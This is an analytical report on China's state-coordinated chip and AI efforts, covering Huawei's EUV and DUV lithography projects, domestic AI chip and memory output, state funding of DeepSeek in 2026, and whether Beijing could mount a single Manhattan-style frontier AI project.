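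According to Reuters, the government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state research institutes with thousands of engineers. The work belongs to the chip strategy that Ding oversees, though Reuters does not say which office gives the orders. An optics institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Changchun solved one of the main problems, getting light into the machine's optical system. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress.

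Former ASML employees made the prototype possible. Many were recently retired engineers born in China, who knew the technology and had fewer professional ties restraining them. In 2019 China began a drive to recruit chip experts working abroad, offering signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with the bonus, then recognized former colleagues on the project who were also using false names.

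The team salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through companies that hid the real buyer. It also used export-restricted parts from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components of EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and the graduates earn a bonus when they succeed.

The bomb programme also kept its people isolated, but the state could post them to the desert. In Shenzhen it has used pay and contracts to get a similar result. Huawei employees on chip teams often sleep at work and cannot go home during the week, and managers keep the teams apart so that few people know the whole plan. This is new evidence that the state can run a large secret project inside a market economy, at least for most of a year after the prototype started working. The hardest remaining task is to make the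 parts work together, and keeping engineers from talking to each other probably makes that harder.

Like the bomb designers, the team also knows that its goal is possible. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that the Chinese engineers are not starting from zero because commercial EUV already exists. They can study real components as well as papers and patents.

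The Chinese dates of 2028 and 2030 are for working chips from a prototype, and a machine for sale would come later. Comparing them with ASML's timeline is therefore misleading, because ASML's 18 years ran from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. Second-hand parts may be enough for one prototype, but an industry needs suppliers who can make the same parts repeatedly. A lithography machine also has to print thousands of wafers accurately before a factory can depend on it, whereas a single successful test was enough for the bomb in 1964.

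### How solid the evidence is

Reuters based its description of the machine on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. A third source supported the account of Huawei's role. Huawei, the State Council and the industry ministry did not respond. Reuters could check some of the surrounding facts in public records, including policy documents on the bonuses, patent filings by a former ASML light-source expert, and auction listings for old ASML equipment. These records show that China was recruiting such experts and that old ASML equipment was for sale, but not that the prototype works.

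Later statements support parts of the story. In their March 2026 article, the executives said that different Chinese institutions had made breakthroughs in EUV light sources, optics and the stage that moves the wafer, but nobody had yet combined them into a complete system. This makes the components more believable but suggests that the prototype is still far from a usable machine. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that Chinese EUV tools were in development but gave no timetable (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). He also acknowledged that China still relied on DUV (ChinaTechNews, *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture*, 2026).

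As of August 2026 the Shenzhen prototype had not exposed a wafer, Tom's Hardware reported. Several Chinese groups are working on the light source, and their published results can be set against commercial ones:

| Measure | Chinese result | Commercial level |
|---|---|---|
| Light output, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup | 15 watts | about 600 watts |
| Light output, Harbin Institute of Technology | about 100 watts | about 600 watts |
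| Share of laser energy turned into EUV light, Lin Nan's team | 3.42% | about 5.5% |

A weak light source slows the machine even if everything else works, because less light means longer exposures. Langdao Silex showed its prototype in October 2026, claimed that 90 percent of the components were Chinese, and expects to need three to five years to reach mass production (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). No published evidence connects the startup to the Shenzhen machine.

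Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-backed projects have to show results and that prototypes attract funding. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspected that the announcements were meant partly to persuade Washington that its controls were useless. Ahn also recalled the excitement a few years earlier over a Chinese DUV machine, but had not yet heard of a factory using it in mass production.

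The executives' plan is also evidence against the 2028 date. By 2030 they want stable production at 14 nanometres with Chinese technology and a trial line at 7 nanometres, neither of which requires EUV. If they expected EUV machines in quantity by then, they would presumably aim for more advanced chips. A first chip from the prototype around 2030 seems possible, but large-scale production by then does not.

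### Huawei as coordinator

Huawei seems to do similar work for DUV, where progress is easier to see. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that Huawei plays "a project management role" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). Lin said a prototype achieves nothing on its own, because thousands of suppliers and customers have to act together.

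Much of Huawei's influence comes from its investments and purchases. Its venture arm, Habo, has invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics, and in RSLaser, which makes light sources, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Chinese machines still depend on foreign suppliers for the parts both firms work on. Huawei is also testing a DUV machine from the Shanghai firm Yuliangsheng on its own production lines, and SMIC is testing it too.

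Huawei's role solves a problem that the earlier programmes never did. The panel that approved the Hanxin chip lost nothing when the chip turned out to be fake, and the 863 Program often could not find a suitable company to lead a project. Huawei needs the chips itself, will lose money if a machine does not work, and has enough engineers to judge what its suppliers tell it.

The arrangement also has weaknesses. According to TrendForce, Huawei competes with Cambricon, Alibaba and other AI chip designers for SMIC's limited capacity, and they have reason to worry about a rival that organizes the tool supply. Huawei also had an unusual motive to lead, because American controls had threatened its survival since 2019. A company that could still buy what it needed abroad might be much less willing. Huawei has denied any affiliation with SiCarrier, the toolmaker from which Yuliangsheng emerged, so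 outsiders have to infer Huawei's role from investments and anonymous accounts.

Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan, took in engineers from two rivals, Yuliangsheng and the older state-backed lithography firm SMEE. It then began producing immersion DUV machines in 2026, according to a source cited in Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. This is the kind of consolidation the chip executives wanted, but the known money came from one city. The company's two shareholders are state-owned Shanghai firms, and the Big Fund is not among them.

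Reports in July put planned output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, but the Financial Times later reported that Yuliangsheng was aiming for 12 by the end of 2026. ASML ships around 130 immersion machines in a typical year. JP Morgan analysts told clients that making a handful of machines is very different from making ones that a factory can run at high volume. Chinese chipmakers still buy ASML's DUV machines.

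### Lenses, memory and the number of AI chips

Optics remain the weakest part of China's EUV and DUV machines. Reuters' sources said the EUV prototype lagged mainly because the researchers could not get optical systems like those from the German firm Zeiss. Even the Yuliangsheng DUV machine reportedly uses Zeiss lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses may have come from the second-hand market. The Changchun institute has offered lithography researchers "uncapped" salaries, but making EUV mirrors takes experience that higher pay cannot quickly replace.

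SMIC has to make advanced chips on older machines. Its newest process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips, according to Epoch AI. TrendForce estimates that only about 20 percent of the chips made on N+3 and its successor work.

Large chips suffer most, because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect:

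working share = e^(−defects per unit of area × area)

Epoch AI believes this is why Huawei shrank each piece of computing silicon in its main AI chip from about 665 square millimetres to about 400. If 20 percent of the larger pieces worked, about 38 percent of the smaller ones would work on the same process, so each wafer would produce nearly twice as much usable silicon. However, each smaller piece has less computing power.

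Analysts disagree about whether N+3 is good enough for AI chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) used a phone processor to conclude that it was not good enough, because too few large chips would work. But Epoch AI says Huawei is using N+3 for its newest AI chip, while TrendForce lists Huawei among the companies that still rely on the older N+2 process.

For now, memory limits output even more than the processors do. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of layers of DRAM stacked on top of each other, and China's main DRAM maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce it in quantity. Huawei has got by with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and with slower Chinese memory in one version of its chip. Epoch AI compares the two companies' expected production in 2026:

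| | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.88 million |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 23 million |

Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's by this measure. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The Big Fund invested in Piotech Jianke to address this bottleneck, but a new bonding machine has to work reliably in a memory factory before it can increase AI chip output.

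Huawei is trying to make up for the shortage of good lithography with its own technique, LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits to fit more transistors into the same area. Epoch AI expects the first AI chip made this way in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to ship stacked processors made on a much finer process.

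## State laboratories, state money and state computing in AI, 2017 to now

### The 2017 plan and the national team

In July 2017, when Chinese companies could still buy any chip Nvidia sold, the State Council published a national plan to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the work, setting up advisory committees and steering money into research and applications. Officials thought of AI mostly as separate uses, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. They did not plan for one very large general model, because hardly anyone was building one yet.

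The plan didn't need a new funding system because it mostly directed existing government venture funds toward AI. Such funds dated from 2005, and officials had been creating more than 200 a year since 2013. They reached inland provinces where private investors seldom went. Chinese AI startups received 48 percent of the world's equity investment in the field in 2017, up from 11 percent in 2016. The plan can't explain most of that jump because the plan came out halfway through the year.

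In November 2017 the science ministry named the first members of an AI "national team" and gave each a field. Baidu got self-driving cars, Alibaba city management, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech. According to MERICS, each company was supposed to build a network of users and suppliers in its field and set the field's standards. The members had no joint project. The ministry gave each one a field it was already good at, which avoided asking rivals to share their work.

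Officials used the same method for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In July 2023 they picked Baidu, Huawei, Qihoo 360, China Mobile, iFlytek and Alibaba to develop national standards under the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. That month Liang Wenfeng, who ran a hedge fund in Hangzhou, founded DeepSeek. As a new company with no products, it had no chance of joining the group. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, China's leadership seemed surprised by the success of the country's own developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

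### WuDao, PengCheng Mind and the company models

The state also paid laboratories to build their own models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute that the science ministry and the city of Beijing set up in 2018, released WuDao 2.0 in June 2021. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments founded in 2018, worked with Huawei on the language model PanGu-α and later built its own, PengCheng Mind. Both Shenzhen models used Huawei's Ascend chips and its MindSpore software.

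Developers usually describe a model's size by its parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training. The state models were large for their time:

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory | April 2021 | 200 billion |
| WuDao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion |
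| PengCheng Mind | Peng Cheng Laboratory | 2023 | 200 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 billion |

WuDao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, and the newspapers made much of this. But it was a mixture-of-experts model, in which only a small part of the network works on any one word, whereas GPT-3 used all its parameters every time. The count also leaves out how much text a model learned from. A common rule of thumb for the total work of training covers both:

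calculations = 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text

PanGu-α was trained on roughly 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), GPT-3 on 300 billion, and DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, on 14.8 trillion. The rule gives about 5 × 10²² calculations for PanGu-α, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3. PanGu-α was slightly bigger than GPT-3 but used about a sixth of the computation in training, and DeepSeek-V3 used nearly 70 times as much as PanGu-α. Both Chinese teams used 2,048 chips, but DeepSeek's came from Nvidia and were considerably faster. DeepSeek could also draw on more than three additional years of published research.

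The models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu became widely used products, while WuDao and PengCheng Mind did not. This is probably partly because a company learns from its customers every day what its model gets wrong, while a laboratory can satisfy its sponsor with its model's size and test scores. The Shenzhen laboratory also had to prove that Huawei's chips and software could train a large model at all. DeepSeek was free to use the best chips it could get, and Liang's hedge fund had bought thousands from Nvidia before the export controls.

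Companies could also offer shares. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led WuDao, co-founded Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who also worked on WuDao, founded Moonshot. The Academy's money therefore helped produce leading models, though under other names and owners. Peng Cheng Laboratory built models and also lent out its equipment. MERICS mentions that the laboratory worked with Baidu on a way to train models jointly across the cloud, and cites a 2023 review describing such laboratories as crucial for pooling talent and funding from government, companies and universities.

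Some scientists thought the state had let too many developers build large models, of which China had 79 by May 2023. Zhang Yunquan, a computing researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a delegate to a national advisory body, complained that the "battle of a hundred models" had scattered the country's computing power and delayed a model of national standing. He wanted the state to form teams as it had for Two Bombs, One Satellite. His complaint was reasonable, because most of the 79 models were useless. But a planner who had cut the field to a handful of teams that spring would have chosen Baidu and perhaps Peng Cheng Laboratory, and could not have chosen DeepSeek, which did not yet exist.

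### DeepSeek's first outside money

Liang funded DeepSeek for its first three years. In the spring of 2026 it sought outside investors for the first time, and early reports suggested that the state would lead the investment. Bloomberg Law's *China's Chip Fund in Talks to Lead DeepSeek Funding, FT Says* (2026) relayed a report of 6 May that the Big Fund was discussing an investment at a valuation of about $45 billion. Two days later The Information reported that Liang planned to invest the most himself.

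DeepSeek's funding round closed in mid-June with more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, puts the total at around 51 billion yuan, of which Liang supplied about 20 billion (39 percent), the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The state investor, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, supplied about 0.98 billion (2 percent).

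The two state funds are financially linked. The national AI fund dates from January 2025 and works under the guidance of the industry and finance ministries, according to The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025). It has 60.06 billion yuan. *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that phase three of the Big Fund contributed 60 billion of this as the sole limited partner, an investor that provides money but leaves daily decisions to a manager. Guozhi Investment, a separate state-backed company in Shanghai, manages the fund.

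Money from the Big Fund reached DeepSeek through a fund that the Big Fund almost entirely finances, but no state fund led the round. The May report may have described this investment under the parent fund's name, or it may have described a larger deal that the two sides never concluded. Public evidence doesn't show which.

The national AI fund did get something the others lacked. Every other investor had to put its money into a partnership that Liang controls, give up its votes and keep its shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. The state fund stayed outside the partnership. It did not get many votes, though. DeepSeek was worth around 330 billion yuan after the round, by the estimate in 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, so the fund's stake was:

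0.98 ÷ 330 = about 0.3 percent

A holding of that size is too small to decide a vote, but it makes the state a shareholder, and under Chinese company law a shareholder can ask to see the accounts. None of the reports mentions a veto or a board seat. The fund's stated purpose was to invest early and in small companies, and by June 2026 DeepSeek was no longer small or at an early stage. The fund therefore probably invested more for the connection to DeepSeek than for the return.

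### What the October round changed

DeepSeek started raising money again in July. The Information obtained the details, which 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarizes in Chinese. State investors supplied far more than they had in June:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | about 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | about 330 billion yuan | about 615.5 billion yuan |
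| Largest investors | Liang, 20 billion | Tencent and CATL, 10 billion each |
| Share from state investors | 2% | 27% |
| From the national AI fund | 0.98 billion | about 1 billion |

Twenty-seven percent of 105.5 billion yuan is about 28 billion, up from 1 billion in June. Almost all of the increase came from state companies with businesses of their own. China Mobile and the brokerage CITIC Securities each supplied 7.7 percent of the money in the new investment partnership, an arm of the insurer China Life supplied 4.8 percent, and China Telecom supplied 2.9 percent, according to 杨 (2026), *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*.

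These companies got no voting rights. The partnership works like the one in June, and Liang owns 99 percent of the company that serves as its managing partner. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) calculates that Liang still owns about 67.4 percent of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly. That is just over the two-thirds that Chinese law requires for major changes to a company, and Liang controls a larger share of the votes because Liang's company votes the outside investors' shares.

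The national AI fund is missing from the list of 31 partners, and the company register suggests why. DeepSeek's registered capital, a formal sum much smaller than the money raised, rose by 3.471 million yuan to 19.919 million. The new partnership holds 17.265 percent of the enlarged total, or 3.439 million. Someone else, presumably an existing shareholder, took the remaining 0.032 million, which is 0.93 percent of the increase:

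0.93% × 105.5 billion yuan = about 0.98 billion yuan

This matches what the national AI fund paid in June and is close to the 1 billion yuan reported for October. The fund most likely bought its shares directly again and kept its special position. Its combined stake would be about 0.4 percent.

The negotiations also favored DeepSeek. 杨 reports that one state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from such a partnership. DeepSeek screened the investors behind the investment funds and rejected at least one. Some of those who wanted better terms were told there was nothing to discuss, and DeepSeek disclosed little about itself to investors. In the Big Fund's early years, chip companies had competed to offer its managers directorships, but by October 2026 state companies were competing for a share of DeepSeek on the founder's terms.

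The state companies have no votes, but the computing power or customers they could offer DeepSeek may matter more. China Mobile and China Telecom own data centres and sell cloud services to businesses across the country, so they could provide either through ordinary contracts. No such contract seems to be public.

DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through the round, largely because of the price of chips. During the four months of talks, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips went from about 15 million yuan to 19 million in China, more than five times the price in most other countries. If DeepSeek spent the whole round on such servers:

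105.5 billion ÷ 19 million = about 5,550 servers, or 44,000 chips

That would be about 110,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.7 million for OpenAI, and DeepSeek would have nothing left for salaries and electricity. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes Liang as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models".

### The national computing network

The state has gone furthest in computing infrastructure. In 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) began a programme to link data centres across the country and move more computing work to the west, where land and electricity are cheap. Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei run a related project, the China Computing Net, which combines different kinds of chips and assigns jobs to whichever centre has spare capacity. Gao Wen, the laboratory's director, compared the goal to an electricity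 supply, which people pay for without caring where the power comes from.

In April 2026 the leadership made computing one of six national networks, along with water, power grids, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that by June the country had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity, 177 percent more than a year earlier. Xinhua does not give the numerical precision, but if the figure counts 16-bit calculations, as is usual in China, it equals about 2.2 million H100s. China would then have only about a third more computing capacity than Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI.

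Pooling of computing capacity is still modest. A national service platform is connecting the systems of 31 provinces and regions, and its marketplace has more than 10,000 business users and over 200 suppliers. In Inner Mongolia, electricity costs about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour and data takes at most 5 milliseconds to reach Beijing, which is fast enough for most users of a finished model. The marketplace is much less useful for training a frontier model, which still needs its chips in one place, so the network mainly fills idle data centres.

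### Two trillion yuan in proportion

On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a far larger plan, to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. State telecom companies, mainly China Mobile and China Telecom, would run most of the centres and connect them by 2028. Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including the AI chips. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, and the rest from bank loans and private capital. Power grid work could bring the total to 5 trillion yuan. Bloomberg's sources said the talks were at an early stage and the details could change.

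The headline figure looks smaller once it is spread over the five years:

295 ÷ 5 = $59 billion a year

59 ÷ 725 = about 8 percent

Bloomberg expected leading US technology companies to spend $725 billion on AI in 2026 alone. Labour, construction and components cost less in China, which narrows the real gap somewhat, but not enough to make up for a factor of twelve.

Trivium China objected the next day, in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), that officials had already projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years when they published guidelines for national data infrastructure in January 2025. It called the sum "peanuts" beside the $760 billion it expects the biggest American cloud companies to invest in 2026. Trivium is right about the number, but the two statements may not describe the same money. The officials in 2025 were forecasting how much investment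 their policy would prompt from all sources, while Bloomberg's sources described spending that the state would mostly finance, with named operators and a quota for Chinese chips.

A third official figure came on 31 July, when an NDRC spokesperson said that the computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in 2026–30, and that computing relies mainly on investment by companies. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) treats this as an opportunity for private investors. The figure is double the one given seven weeks earlier, but it seems to be mostly a forecast of what companies will do.

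Companies already spend more in a year than either figure works out to annually. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese AI capital spending will double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026 and exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027.

| Spending on AI infrastructure | Per year |
|---|---|
| Reported state plan, average over five years | 400 billion yuan |
| NDRC forecast for computing networks, average over five years | 800 billion yuan |
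| Chinese companies in 2026, by Rhodium Group's estimate | 932 billion yuan |

Rhodium based its estimate on 13 listed companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026), so it may leave out ByteDance, TikTok's unlisted owner and one of the biggest buyers. Some listed companies are state-owned, so the rows may also overlap, and adding them together could count some spending twice. The investment bank Jefferies has figures for only three private companies. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 126 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026). At that pace, the three would outspend the whole state plan.

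Even so, Rhodium puts China's AI construction at only 15 to 20 percent of the American level, and doubts that companies can keep it up. Their AI laboratories bring in less than 8 percent of what the companies are spending on infrastructure. China's AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the report, expects money to be a tighter limit than chips in the long run. State bonds would be most useful in that case, because the government can keep building through a slump in which private companies have to stop.

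For the next few years, however, a shortage of chips would constrain the plan. At the price of Huawei's Horinger data centre, $59 billion would pay for about 750,000 H100-equivalents a year, or about 85 percent of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Huawei's output should grow, and other Chinese firms also make AI chips, but the state telecom companies would be competing with Alibaba and Tencent for the same supply. Until the factories produce more, much of the state's money would go to chips that other Chinese companies would otherwise have bought.

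### Pressure over chips

Beijing has several ways to influence what private companies buy. After R1 made DeepSeek famous, the authorities encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the training runs kept failing, even with a team of Huawei engineers in DeepSeek's office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training, used Ascend chips to run finished models, and missed the new model's planned launch date. The report relied on unnamed sources, but if it is broadly correct, official encouragement delayed China's best-known AI company by several months, though problems with data apparently contributed.

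DeepSeek evidently did not give up Nvidia afterwards, since the price of Nvidia servers helped determine how much it raised in October 2026. The government had good reason to tolerate this, because a strict ban on foreign chips would have guaranteed Huawei a customer but weakened the model that officials were proud of.

Other companies have moved further towards Chinese chips. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reports that ByteDance was giving Chinese chips a larger share of its budget, partly to follow Beijing's wishes and partly to protect itself against American restrictions. In the same period, Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, but none had shipped by June. Bloomberg took this as a sign that Beijing was becoming more confident in Chinese hardware.

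Washington may have done more than Beijing to move Chinese AI developers to domestic chips. Many had trained their best models on Nvidia chips in rented data centres abroad, mostly in South-East Asia, where Chinese planners could not reassign the capacity. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on such remote access. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that within weeks all three companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, and that Tencent was considering moving as much as half. Zhipu, now also called Z.AI, had fallen behind schedule on its next main model, and Moonshot warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

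### Power to forbid and power to combine

Between 2020 and 2022, the leadership showed how much it can forbid technology companies to do. It halted the share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and opened a security investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. State bodies also took board seats at some technology companies. No large company openly defied these measures.

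Companies have bargained more successfully over rules that would stop them from working at all. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed requiring AI models' training data and output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. Scholars published objections and Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version in July was much milder, and the NDRC, whose main concern is growth, had become its second signatory. The leadership had the power to impose the first draft, but doing so would have crippled an industry that it wanted to catch up with America.

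The state also limits foreign travel by people who work in AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear they might reveal secrets or be detained. DeepSeek's parent company reportedly kept the passports of some employees. Such limits keep knowledge in the country, but they don't move researchers between Chinese laboratories. They may also prompt people with options abroad to leave earlier, while they still can.

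Prohibitions are comparatively easy to enforce. An official makes one decision and can then see whether a sale went ahead or a traveller boarded a plane. Combining several companies' research requires cooperation, which is much harder to check. DeepSeek would have to give Alibaba unpublished methods, and both would have to lend good people to a project whose success might help a competitor. Either could send its second-best team and report full compliance. Beijing's city government tried a mild version of this with a partnership plan for advanced AI, under which it expects capable companies to share computing power and technology with others. MERICS doubted whether they would set competition aside to do so.

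Officials used both a ban and a travel restriction against Manus, a startup with Chinese founders that makes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own). Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators opened a review, reportedly kept two of the founders from leaving China, and moved to undo the sale. Manus and Meta separated, and in October 2026 Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that Manus had raised more than $500 million, was reopening its Beijing office and was hiring heavily. The intervention brought jobs and know-how back to China, but it also left the country with one more independent company competing for the same engineers and chips.

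## Whether the precedents carry over to one frontier AI effort

### Ability and intention

In early 2025 several American companies were building clusters of 100,000 AI chips, but no Chinese company was. In a ChinaTalk debate between two invented speakers, one said that export controls had left China short of chips. The other replied that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but that they were scattered across small data centres because no investor believed in the goal enough to gather them. The speakers thus disagreed about whether China was unable or unwilling to build such a cluster.

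The past programmes mainly show what the state could do once its leaders had chosen a goal. They offer little help in guessing whether Xi Jinping would choose a single frontier AI effort. Evidence about intention has to come from plans, budgets and orders to officials. Intention and ability can also differ, since the leadership clearly wanted China to make 70 percent of its own chips by 2025 but could not do it, and it might be able to merge its AI laboratories even though it has never tried.

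Ability also affects intention, because leaders who know that chips are scarce may settle on goals that need fewer of them. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, by Kyle Chan, attributes China's approach to both necessity and policy. When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. This helps to separate the two explanations, because a leadership that cared most about training one frontier model soon would have taken the chips.

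### The case for repeating the old method

Zhang Yunquan made the most direct proposal, calling for state teams like those of Two Bombs, One Satellite. Zhang wanted "sovereign-level foundation models" (MERICS's translation) as well as specialized supercomputers and AI chips. The precedents fit the supercomputers and chips better than the models, because engineers can specify a faster supercomputer or a copy of a known chip in advance. The Tianhe machines and the Shenzhen EUV prototype show that the state can organize such work.

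The political scientist Tai Ming Cheung has the fullest theory of why the old method worked. *China's Effective Model of Technological Advancement* (Cheung 2022) calls it "Selective Authoritarian Mobilization and Innovation" and lists disciplined choice of projects among its strengths. But Cheung wrote in 2025 that selectivity had stopped being a core feature by the early 2000s, and the name now begins with "Strong" instead of "Selective". This weakens the case for repeating the method, since a poor country could finish a few projects only by turning down the rest.

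Cheung also describes a more recent precedent than the bomb. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the leadership concluded that China was in grave danger and started the 995 Program, which developed anti-ship ballistic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and stealth fighters under the direct supervision of top leaders. By contrast, the 863 Program, which began in calmer times, had what Cheung calls a shoestring budget. The state could evidently still mobilize after two decades of market reform, at least when its leaders felt threatened. However, the army was again the customer and state weapons makers did the work, so the 995 Program is weak evidence about private companies.

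Beijing could organize a joint AI project as a national innovation consortium, a form it already uses. Cheung counts about two dozen of these consortia, each led by a central state-owned company, with universities, institutes and private firms taking part. Their fields include industrial software and computing networks. Cheung does not list AI models among them, but officials would be familiar with the structure of a consortium led by China Mobile with DeepSeek as a member.

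Matthew Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, focuses more on Beijing's intentions. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), he argues that the Party now plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The 2017 plan already listed general models as a research goal. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two ministries backed a new institute for general AI, and in April 2025 Xi urged the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. The State Council's AI Plus plan followed that August, with milestones up to 2035. Johnson treats frontier research and wide use of AI as mutually supporting parts of one strategy.

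The Chinese term that Johnson translates as AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". After the Politburo used it in 2023, the People's Daily explained it as AI that can handle several tasks instead of one, according to ChinaTalk. The industry ministry then included it, alongside the Metaverse, in a funding round for projects that planned data centres with just 1,024 chips. In *America and China Are Racing to Different AI Futures* (2025), an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, technology analyst Selena Xu points out that the AI Plus plan never mentions AGI.

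Johnson argues persuasively that China's leaders want general models under national control, but that doesn't mean they want one organization to build them. China has already had an "AI megaproject", which according to ChinaTalk spent only about $300 million, on dozens of small research projects.

### The case against

Li (2025), in *America's Genesis Mission*, discusses an American programme that combines national laboratories' data and computers for scientific AI. Li argues that the Manhattan Project succeeded because it concentrated on particular problems in physics and engineering to get a single breakthrough, whereas AI advances through constant changes to data, algorithms and computing, and nobody can predict which line of research will succeed. Li also doubts that agencies, universities and technology companies would share their core data and intellectual property. Li Yan directs an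 institute at a state think tank in Beijing, and so has reasons to belittle an American programme. The argument applies equally well to China, although Li never makes that connection.

Several American specialists think Beijing has priorities other than AGI. Chan (2026) testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and instead want AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and robots. Chan does compare one Chinese programme, the drive for a self-sufficient chip supply chain, to the Manhattan Project. So the leadership is willing to concentrate resources today, and it has chosen to concentrate them on chips.

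Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the podcast Your Undivided Attention that China probably has fewer than five million leading chips. He argues that if the government wanted to put them into one huge project, it would not tell local officials everywhere to use AI in health care and manufacturing, because those uses need chips too. American Affairs reports that one such instruction, the AI Plus plan, calls for 70 percent "deep integration" of AI in six areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

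Sheehan concedes that the conflict depends on how many chips the project would need, and that he cannot rule out a secret stockpile in western China. Xu doubts that anyone could smuggle in enough chips without American intelligence or Nvidia noticing, but that objection does not apply to chips that Huawei makes. Irene Zhang, in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (2026), thinks a secret model would be fairly easy to hide, because satellite pictures of a data centre do not show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used.

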